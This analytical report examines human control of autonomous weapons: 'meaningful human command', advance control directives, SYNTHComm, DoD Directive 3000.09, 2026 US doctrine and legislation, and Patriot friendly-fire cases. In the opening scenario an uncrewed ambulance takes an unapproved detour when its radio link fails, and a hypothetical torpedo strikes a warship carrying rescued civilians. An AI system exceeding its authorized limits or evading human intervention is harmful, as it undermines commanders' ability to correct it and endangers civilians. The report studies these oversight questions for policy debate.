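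### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

In the story, an explosion leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defenses rule out a helicopter, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander and recommend what to do if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time.

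The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, as a soldier would, and sets off. It raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without a reply. The commander receives the report during the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

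Hepworth and colleagues see the detour as mission command working as it would between people. A sensible human driver would probably have done the same. But the order did not say what the vehicle should do if it could not reach the commander, so its software had to supply a rule, which gave the vehicle more freedom when contact failed. This seems reasonable for an unarmed ambulance, but in an armed vehicle the same rule would let an enemy loosen the commander's limits by jamming the radio.

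The vehicle also never has to choose between saving the soldier and staying hidden. Suppose the bleeding restarts halfway. The software estimates that on the covered route the soldier has a 40 percent chance of dying and the enemy a 10 percent chance of detecting the vehicle. On the open route the figures are 15 and 30 percent. If the software adds the two risks together, the covered route scores 50 and the open route 45, so the vehicle takes the open route. If it counts detection double, the scores are 60 and 75, and the vehicle stays on the covered route. "Concealment before speed" implies that detection should count for more, but not how much more. Somebody has to choose that number, possibly an engineer who has never met the commander.

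The commander would learn more by asking the vehicle what it would do if the bleeding restarted or the radio failed than by having it repeat its orders. It could repeat them perfectly under either weighting, so repetition would not reveal the problem.

### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of the fear that autonomous weapons might roam over a wide area for a long time with no supervisor. It stands for the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon to answer for its effects. Nobody has produced a definition that everyone accepts, but Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund, list four elements that most versions share:

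- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon.
- They can intervene, with enough time to understand the situation first.
- Testing has shown that the weapon behaves predictably and reliably.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the phrase with "meaningful human command". A commander would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would choose how to act within them. It could even break its task into parts and delegate them to other machines. The proposal still requires training, testing and accountability, but not that a person always be able to intervene.

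Supporters of this approach want to solve a practical problem. An army buys autonomous machines because they can work quickly and without constant contact. If a person must always be able to step in, the army loses much of that speed, and the enemy has a radio link to attack. Supporters add that armies already assign responsibility through command, so officers would find the approach familiar.

There is a good case against rules that require a live link at all times. The case against meaningful human control in general, which Hepworth and colleagues portray as micromanagement, is weaker because three of the four elements can be satisfied before a weapon leaves its base. Someone who accepts limits on delegation set before activation could call that arrangement either control or command.

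Predictability is also a problem. Hepworth and colleagues want systems to behave predictably, but write elsewhere that their approach does not try to predict what a machine will do, because this may not always be possible. Instead, they would shape its choices with constraints and preferences. A commander can take responsibility for a machine without knowing its exact route, but this is much harder without knowing what target it will choose.

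Hepworth and colleagues consider the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody is accountable for what a machine does, largely mistaken because a chain of human decisions always leads to deploying the machine. This is true, but the chain only identifies the people who sent the machine. It does not establish that any of them could have expected the particular harm. Hepworth and colleagues would also hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That suits a joint effort, but a court or a bereaved family will usually want to know which person made the mistake.

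Diplomats have changed their wording too. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase allows different arrangements at sea and in a city. It only partly supports the case for "command", because the experts added "judgement" but kept "control".

### Advance control directives

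The term "meaningful human command" comes from *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier chapter with the same main title. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wanted a way to keep people responsible when they cannot follow events as they happen. A cyber defense may act too fast for anyone to follow, an undersea drone may do nothing for so long that nobody keeps watching, and a swarm may do too many things at once.

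Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. With an advance control directive, people would likewise make the difficult decisions beforehand, with time to think and consult experts, and the machine would carry them out later.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Military units | They collect information on their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain |
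| Simulation | The commander, with legal, technical and operational experts | They slow fast events down and speed slow ones up until people can judge the machine's behavior |
| Drafting | The same team | They set permitted and forbidden actions, and the conditions that trigger each |
| Check | The same team | They confirm in simulation that the machine has received and interpreted its orders correctly |
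| Signature | The commander | He or she approves the directive and accepts responsibility for actions within it |
| Operation | The machine | It compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, acts as authorized and keeps a record |
| Review | The commander | He or she studies the record once contact returns and improves the next directive |

The document would describe the machine, the conditions in which it can operate, the authorized missions, the legal obligations and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also separate functions the manufacturer is responsible for from behavior the commander authorized. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a more senior commander should understand each directive below them and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

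Devitt holds that a commander who signs in advance remains responsible when the machine acts only if the commander decided freely, knew the relevant facts, was capable of the decision and could reasonably foresee its consequences. An officer who signs after a misleading briefing does not meet these conditions, just as a patient's directive loses force if doctors withheld information. For the legal argument, she relies on Liivoja and colleagues, who argue that a weapon far from its operator in distance and time can remain under command as long as an identifiable person directs it and answers for it.

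Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also counts against her proposal. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a large body of evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations about future care cover what eventually happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind, and that planners can limit it to functions they can foresee.

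Two other differences seem more serious. Patients decide what may happen to their own bodies, while a commander decides what may happen to other people, who have not consented. And a doctor or relative judges whether a patient's directive fits the situation, but the machine would have to make that judgment itself.

### An order that didn't foresee the case

Devitt lists sending torpedoes to disable a ship as one possible use. Suppose a captain signs a directive on Monday for a torpedo to wait in a strait for 48 hours. It may attack one class of enemy warship inside a box ten kilometers wide, but not if a merchant ship is within two kilometers. On Tuesday night a ferry sinks in the strait, and an enemy warship stops and takes 200 passengers aboard. The warship's engine noise matches the description, it is inside the box, and no merchant ship is near, so the torpedo attacks.

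The machine has done exactly what the captain authorized, but the captain would almost certainly have called off the attack. Whether the captain is still responsible depends on what was foreseeable. Ferries cross the strait every day and ships often rescue people at sea, so an investigator could reasonably say that the team should have considered this possibility. Devitt wants commanders to answer for omissions as well as actions, and under her scheme the captain would be responsible.

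If the civilians were aboard for a reason that no careful planner would have imagined, then by Devitt's own conditions neither the captain nor the torpedo is morally responsible for their deaths. The directive would help an investigator find where responsibility ends, but it would not extend that responsibility. A careless team can also use the directive as an excuse, because the fewer scenarios they examine, the more they can call unforeseen. An inquiry should therefore ask what a reasonable commander would have considered, a standard international courts already use to judge civilian harm.

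Devitt might add a rule to hold fire in unfamiliar situations, but it would not apply here because nothing in the torpedo's data looks unfamiliar. She also admits that it is very hard to build a system that detects when its judgment is unreliable. The team could forbid attacks on stationary warships, but then an enemy captain who learned of the rule could stay safe by stopping.

The approach of Hepworth and colleagues might work better here. If the torpedo also had the purpose of the order, to keep warships away from a landing beach, its software might determine that a stationary ship was no immediate threat and wait. But the same reasoning could lead it to chase a moving warship out of the box. One sensible compromise would let an armed machine use the commander's purpose as a reason to do less than its limits allow, but never more. That rule would have prevented the ambulance's detour,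 so planners might relax it for unarmed vehicles. It is also risky in air defense, where doing less can mean letting a missile through.

### Can it be right to act when nobody can intervene?

The defense of such systems starts with a comparison to ordinary weapons. Nobody can call back a shell once a gunner fires it, but most people still hold the gunner responsible. If a person may decide to strike 30 seconds before impact, it is not obvious why they may never decide 30 hours before, especially since the longer period allows time for advice and reflection. Devitt adds the case of robots that search a collapsed mine beyond radio range. Acting without supervision is clearly acceptable there, so any objection to a weapon must concern what it does. She does not claim that any particular weapon passes the test, only that any weapon people consider justified should have a directive explaining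 why.

The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. According to Devitt's summary, it would require effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that users cannot easily anticipate or limit what autonomous weapons will do.

A stronger reply is that the captain lacked the facts needed to decide. An attacker has to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and both judgments depend on who is present at the moment of attack. However carefully the captain thought on Monday, the decision covered a type of situation rather than the particular one the victims were in. The captain could not weigh the lives of 200 passengers who had not yet boarded the warship.

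The shell example therefore supports unsupervised action only while the facts the person relied on are likely to remain true. On this view, a weapon that nobody can recall may be permissible for 30 hours in a remote stretch of deep ocean, but for almost no time in a busy street.

### SYNTHComm

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University want people to stay more closely involved. Their model, synthesized command (SYNTHComm), which they first set out in a September 2025 essay for INSS, divides oversight among three groups. Designers write the system's basic logic, operational commanders set the mission and its ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in contact and can override the machine. Software that sorts intelligence could have considerable freedom, but a person would have to approve each target. Annett and Giordano accept that this causes delay but argue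 that it gives people time to judge more accurately.

In Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, the model covers five levels of autonomy, and the human's task changes at each.

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Collects data and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the results |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and makes predictions | Question the assumptions behind them |
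| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and conduct required reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and assign accountability beforehand |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex environments | Validate it before use and restrict it through doctrine |

They also call for mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. The level could change with the mission and its risks.

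Annett and Giordano claim that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. This is plausible, since a crew that questions every recommendation may use a highly automated system more safely than a bored crew uses a simple one. But they report no experiment or operational data to support the claim, and they cite no study when they say that AI tools in surveillance work have already narrowed the options people see.

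The claim is hard to confirm because, in their own table, people move further from the decision as autonomy rises from level 1 to level 5, so engagement and autonomy change together. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the software the same, give some operators enforced reviews and others a passive display, and count the wrong attacks. Of the studies already described, the drone simulation by Xu and colleagues comes closest to this test. Pilots who supervised more drones knew less about each one's condition, although the drones were no more autonomous. This supports the idea that engagement can weaken without an increase in autonomy, but the experiment did not measure wrong attacks.

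Human engagement reduces risk only where a person could change the outcome. A robot that moves boxes in an empty depot may be safe with nobody engaged, and close attention won't help a crew if a missile reaches them before anyone can react.

Checkpoints also work poorly when communications fail, because no field supervisor can approve the next step and the checkpoint model does not settle whether the machine should wait. Hepworth and colleagues would sometimes let it continue, while Devitt would set a written rule beforehand. Devitt's approach is the easiest of the three to inspect, since a lawyer can read the rule before the mission starts.

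### What AI does to officers

AI can also affect mission command when every subordinate is human. Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, argues in Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* that AI may centralize command without anyone intending it. If every lieutenant consults the same model, they all have something close to a single adviser. US Army doctrine values mission command partly because it draws on subordinates' ingenuity, and a shared adviser could make their ideas more alike.

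Lipsky takes his title from Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in the Crimean War and later portrayed generals as seeing patterns in battle where none existed. Tolstoy thought that countless small causes decided events, and Lipsky infers that the officer closest to the ground is most likely to notice them. AI seems able to gather all those details, but Lipsky worries that it will repeat the generals' error by applying old patterns to new situations, and that a lieutenant will trust what is on the screen over a sergeant who can see the enemy.

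His argument that AI copes badly with new problems draws on research into 2025 models, so it may date quickly. The argument about a shared adviser should last longer, because even a much better model would give every unit the same bad advice when it was wrong. An army could reduce this risk by using several independent models, though it would then need a way to choose between conflicting answers.

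The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* takes the opposite view, that AI can strengthen mission command by sparing junior leaders a flood of data. In one scene, a Ukrainian named Shevchenko sees heat signatures in a ravine. AI suggests, based on supply patterns, that the site is an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without waiting for fuller reports, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the data. The decision is decentralized because nobody at headquarters made it, but this is also the situation Lipsky fears, because Shevchenko acts on a pattern that the software supplied. Whether Shevchenko is showing initiative or deferring to the software depends on whether Shevchenko had the means to question the suggestion and was in the habit of doing so.

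Lipsky would build that habit in three ways. He would keep AI mostly to frequent, simple tasks such as forecasting fuel needs, and give it only a small part in planning battles. Officers would learn to write plans without AI before using it, and would regularly have to prove that they still could. In field exercises, the Army would give them faulty models and grade them on whether they noticed. George Marshall did something similar between the world wars, when he sent infantry students into the field with bad maps. The exercises are the most useful of the three proposals because they would show how many officers follow false advice.

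*The End of Audacity?*, a December 2025 essay by Antonio Salinas and David Gioe for the Modern War Institute, raises a different worry: that commanders who rely on AI will stop taking bold risks. Salinas and Gioe describe three attacks that they think an algorithm would have advised against. At Marathon in 490 BCE, about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground to charge a Persian army at least twice as large. At Gettysburg, about 350 Union soldiers who had almost run out of ammunition charged downhill with bayonets. In June 1944, Eisenhower launched the Normandy invasion during a short break in a storm.

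They did not run a test, and all their examples are gambles that succeeded. A fair test would include bold attacks that ended in disaster. A competent decision aid also wouldn't reject an option just because its chance of success was low, since it would compare that option with the alternatives. If the bayonet charge had a 30 percent chance of working and staying put with empty rifles had 10 percent, the software should recommend the charge. Eisenhower's case suggests that better information can encourage boldness, since Allied forecasters had Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked.

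Salinas and Gioe are more convincing when they ask how armies will design these tools and fit them into military culture. If a commander rejects the software's advice and loses, there will be a record of the rejection, but a commander who loses after following the advice can blame the software. If promotion boards treat these two commanders differently, officers may become cautious even when the software's advice is not cautious.

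## What do armed forces' own rules require?

An American officer who wants to use an autonomous weapon in 2026 must follow the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It is less specific than advance control directives and SYNTHComm, which are only proposals.

The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that weapon designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase. The 2023 glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

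### What must every weapon allow?

The judgment requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It concerns design, and a crew could still use a well-designed weapon carelessly. The directive therefore also requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment.

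Some supporting requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radars in a box ten kilometers wide for 30 minutes. If the drone is still chasing a radar when the time runs out, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The directive requires every weapon it covers to meet these delegation limits.

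The controls must also show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, display the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements would help with the problem DiNapoli described, of an operator who presses "fire" when a light comes on and knows nothing else. They wouldn't solve it completely, because a display can accurately show what the weapon is doing without showing whether the target is the right one.

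### Which weapons need senior approval?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

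Before development, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design allows human judgment, that the weapon and the planned way of using it account for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for results, including realistic tests, adequate training and a completed legal review. Engineers must also have shown they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

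The hypothetical torpedo that attacked a warship carrying rescued ferry passengers would have met the requirement for limits on time and area, and its rule about nearby merchant ships was meant to protect non-targets. A reviewer who asked about rescues at sea might have sent the design back, but the directive doesn't list situations that reviewers must consider, so the result of a review depends largely on which questions they think to ask.

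The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Exempt group | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular flight of bombers |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or saturation attacks by equipment | A ship's gun in automatic mode |
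| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels from equipment | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables a drone's electronics |

The directive requires senior review for a supervised gun that selects people as targets, because both exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment. It does not ban such a gun.

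The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles goes further than the 2012 directive, which allowed this kind of defense for crewed bases, ships and vehicles. To qualify, a gun on a crewed ship must also be defending against a sudden or saturation attack, but the wording for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

The exemptions depend on both the weapon and how a force uses it. An automatic gun that protects a base from rockets needs no senior review. If a regional commander wanted to send the same gun forward to find and attack trucks by itself, the senior officials would have to approve it first.

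A weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. For example, a weapon approved for use against warships in the open ocean would probably need new reviews before use in a busy harbor. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which matters for AI weapons because engineers may update their software often.

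Horowitz emphasizes that the directive doesn't restrict research, prototypes or experiments, since formal development begins after them, but this is only true until someone uses a prototype in an operation. The directive counts operational use as fielding no matter how the system was bought, and specifically includes prototyping efforts. Project Agincourt is supposed to test systems in combat where possible, so an autonomous prototype that attacks real enemies would probably need approval first. An official might reply that a combat trial is an experiment, which the definition of fielding excludes, and the directive doesn't address trials that are both experiments and operational use.

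In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews by the three senior officials. The weapon must still meet the testing rules and the requirement for human judgment, and the services must still conduct a legal review.

### How strict is the review?

Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist based on rules that already applied to all weapons, and argues that it should not burden any service. Critics consider the directive too weak. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that the policy has significant loopholes and notes that it covers only the Defense Department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

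The public record doesn't show how demanding the reviewers are. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be subject to review. If the department published even a few redacted decisions, outsiders could see what level of judgment it considered appropriate for a given weapon. Without published decisions, program managers have to rely on advice from the department's working group on autonomous weapons.

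### What do the tests have to show?

The testing rules apply to exempt weapons too. Engineers must verify that a system meets its specifications and validate that it works for its intended purpose. Testers must then try it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and look for unexpected behavior. For example, a drone that recognizes tanks reliably on a test range may fail when an enemy covers the tanks with branches or sets out inflatable decoys.

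After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires further checks that critical safety features still work. The directive emphasizes "operating states" (roughly, a system's modes) and the ways a system can move between them. Suppose engineers add a mode in which a drone keeps searching on its way home. Testers would have to examine the new mode, and might have to retest the whole drone because it could now switch from "return" to "search" in a way that was impossible before.

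These rules allow for some mistakes. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The department says explicitly that it doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. As in the planner's formula, the harm of a wrong shot is compared with the harm of a missed one, but without numbers, and somebody in each program has to decide what is acceptable.

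The tests also need staff and money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. That office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The services can do much of the testing themselves, but they also want the weapons, so a weaker central office would leave fewer independent people to report failures.

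### Why doesn't the directive require a human in the loop?

The directive requires judgment over "the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment for a whole mission before launch. Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, could therefore comply if it had passed its tests and the senior officials had approved it. He writes that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

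The directive also does not give permission to remove the human everywhere. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. He can imagine software that accurately identifies enemy ships or planes, but thinks it is much harder to show that software can decide whether a person is a combatant. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight. The directive lets reviewers decide what level of human judgment is appropriate, and for a robot in a crowded street they could reasonably decide that a person must approve every shot.

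Officials nevertheless often promise a human in the loop. Horowitz thinks senior leaders sometimes misstate the policy, which he considers almost inevitable in such a large organization. He recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke of a commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has consistently opposed. Some officials may use "human in the loop" to mean only that a person approves each mission.

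### April 2026: the targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack, in April 2026. The new version is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only publicly available edition dates from 2018. The new wording is known from a June 2026 Bloomberg report, which NDTV republished.

According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls a human on the loop. The chapter also suggests that faster wars and rivals' progress with AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

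According to Bloomberg, the document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever automated tools they use. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking.

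Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from several years of work that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts.

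The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the statement is about the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the statement does not specify which decisions count as "critical" or "operational". Phalanx has been able to select and attack targets in automatic mode for decades, so the claim that no technology does this is true only if such older automation does not count as AI. The statement therefore does not guarantee that a person will approve every target in the next war.

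The doctrine also covers targeting, which involves headquarters software that collects reports, proposes targets and matches them with units. The directive may not cover this software, because it applies only to weapon systems. If a headquarters program proposed a target and assigned a drone to it, the drone would have to comply with the directive, but the program might not have to. The wider definition that CSIS wants, covering the whole kill chain, would bring such programs under review, but the department would then have to decide how to distinguish a targeting program from an ordinary intelligence database.

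### June 2026: the president's memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June 5 order requires the updated directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. He did not order the department to keep or remove the phrase about human judgment.

The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy that AI technologies be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This could be stricter than the present directive, which a missile may satisfy even if nobody can contact it after launch to correct it. The drafters could interpret corrective action to include changing the software before the next launch, in which case controllability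 would add little for single-use weapons. If they instead require that operators be able to correct a weapon after launch, some weapons the Pentagon wants for places without communications would be hard to approve.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It was issued during a dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. A supplier's contract could in theory be stricter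 than the directive, but the memorandum makes the government less likely to accept such terms.

In the same story, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. He was describing confidence gained before an attack, which is closer to the directive's approach than to having a person approve each target.

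### June 2026: the Senate committee's bill

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's sections on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority agreed to include. The draft would regulate autonomous weapons, but the committee also encouraged the Pentagon to maximize its use of these technologies.

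| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision | A condition of some exemptions | Systems must allow supervision by human operators |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures to deactivate functions; an attack outside its limits must end or get operator input | Means to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
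| Records | Technology that relevant personnel can audit | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Failures | Monitoring for changes that require new tests | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate |

The draft would also put the existing senior review into law. Like the directive, it would not require a person to approve every target. Its rules on supervision and intervention are closer to requiring a human on the loop, and they raise the same question that the memorandum does about weapons nobody can contact. Congress would have to decide whether a method of intervention must work until impact or only until launch. A strict reading of the draft could rule out some current homing missiles, which the committee presumably did not intend.

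The repository may be the most useful addition. Near misses are much more common than disasters in most fields, and a record of them would show reviewers how a weapon behaves outside its tests. It would work only if crews reported honestly, which they may hesitate to do if a report could stop a popular program or damage a career.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

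### Where do the directive and the bill stand in December 2026?

The updated directive was due on September 3. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave January 25, 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09. Hegseth may have issued an update since then. The 2023 text is the latest version confirmed in public sources, but a planner should check the list before relying on that text.

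The bill had not become law by early December. The committee approved it by 18 votes to nine, but on July 14 the full Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debate. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212. As of November 17, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Defense Daily report on doubtful support for the new autonomous warfare command shows that the final text was still unsettled in December.

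If Congress does not pass a final bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both versions expire. The provisions on human judgment would still have a good chance of returning in the next bill, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. But planners would have to wait longer to learn what the provisions require.

### Britain, NATO and China

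Britain, NATO and China have also published positions on human involvement. Their main statements date from 2021 and 2022, before the American changes, and may not describe current practice.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement from June 2022, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide this involvement by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Under the policy, a British commander could therefore set the area, time and target type and let AI select targets from the ships or vehicles it finds. The statement does not specify which contexts require more involvement than this, just as the American directive does not define "appropriate".

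NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use. They call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording is close to that of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which form part of Directive 3000.09. But NATO's principles cover all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, and don't specify whether a person must approve an attack, which member countries decide for their own forces.

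In a 2022 working paper for the UN experts on lethal autonomous weapons, China divided these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expect. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

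The "unacceptable" category in China's paper is very narrow if a weapon must have all five features. A lethal weapon that attacked without human control would fall outside it if it had an off switch. The "acceptable" category is strict and excludes a missile that nobody can recall. Such a missile, like many weapons that armies want, may therefore fit neither category. The paper was a diplomatic proposal, so it is good evidence of what China was willing to support in negotiations, but not of the orders that Chinese commanders receive.

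All three positions are compatible with some attacks in which no person approves the individual target. Britain comes closest to saying so, because it accepts limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. China has the strictest language about stopping a weapon, but that language applies only to the weapons it calls acceptable.

### What binds a planner?

A planner needs to know what kind of document a rule comes from, because this affects who can change the rule and what happens to someone who ignores it.

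| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The law of war, or the Senate provisions if Congress enacts them | Congress, or governments through treaties | An illegal act, and possibly prosecution |
| Internal policy | Directive 3000.09 | The department's leaders | Discipline, or a halt to the weapon's fielding |
| Doctrine | The 2026 targeting publication | The Joint Staff | A need to justify the decision to superiors |
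| Public assurance | The statement that a human is always in the loop | The department, at any time | Political embarrassment, unless an order contains the same promise |

In practice, law differs from policy mainly in being harder to set aside. The deputy secretary can now waive the senior review, but if Congress put the review into a statute, the department could waive it only as far as the statute allowed. Doctrine is more flexible, and a chapter about future systems does not authorize anyone to field them. A staff that wanted AI to initiate attacks could cite the April doctrine, but the weapon would still have to comply with the directive.

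Some military documents on AI have less force than their subject suggests. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets were in a memo and not a department instruction.

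Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the answers do not prove that anyone fielded an unmonitored weapon. But the office that teaches the guidelines had few staff to help the projects. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Directive 3000.09 also makes monitoring a condition of approval for autonomous weapons that need senior review, so their program managers have a firmer obligation to monitor than the manager of a program that sorts surveillance video.

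A commander who wants to keep a public promise of a human in the loop has to require human approval in the rules of engagement, because the operator must obey those rules and the promise alone does not change what the operator may do.

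## How well do people supervise and stop automated weapons?

Requiring a person to approve or watch each attack is only useful if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. The best-documented evidence comes from Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers that defends against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, although soldiers were supervising the weapon both times.

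In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the shot (human in the loop). In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the accidents.

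### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected the aircraft on radar. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. Patriot shows operators the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explained, so the symbol did not indicate that the target might be an aircraft.

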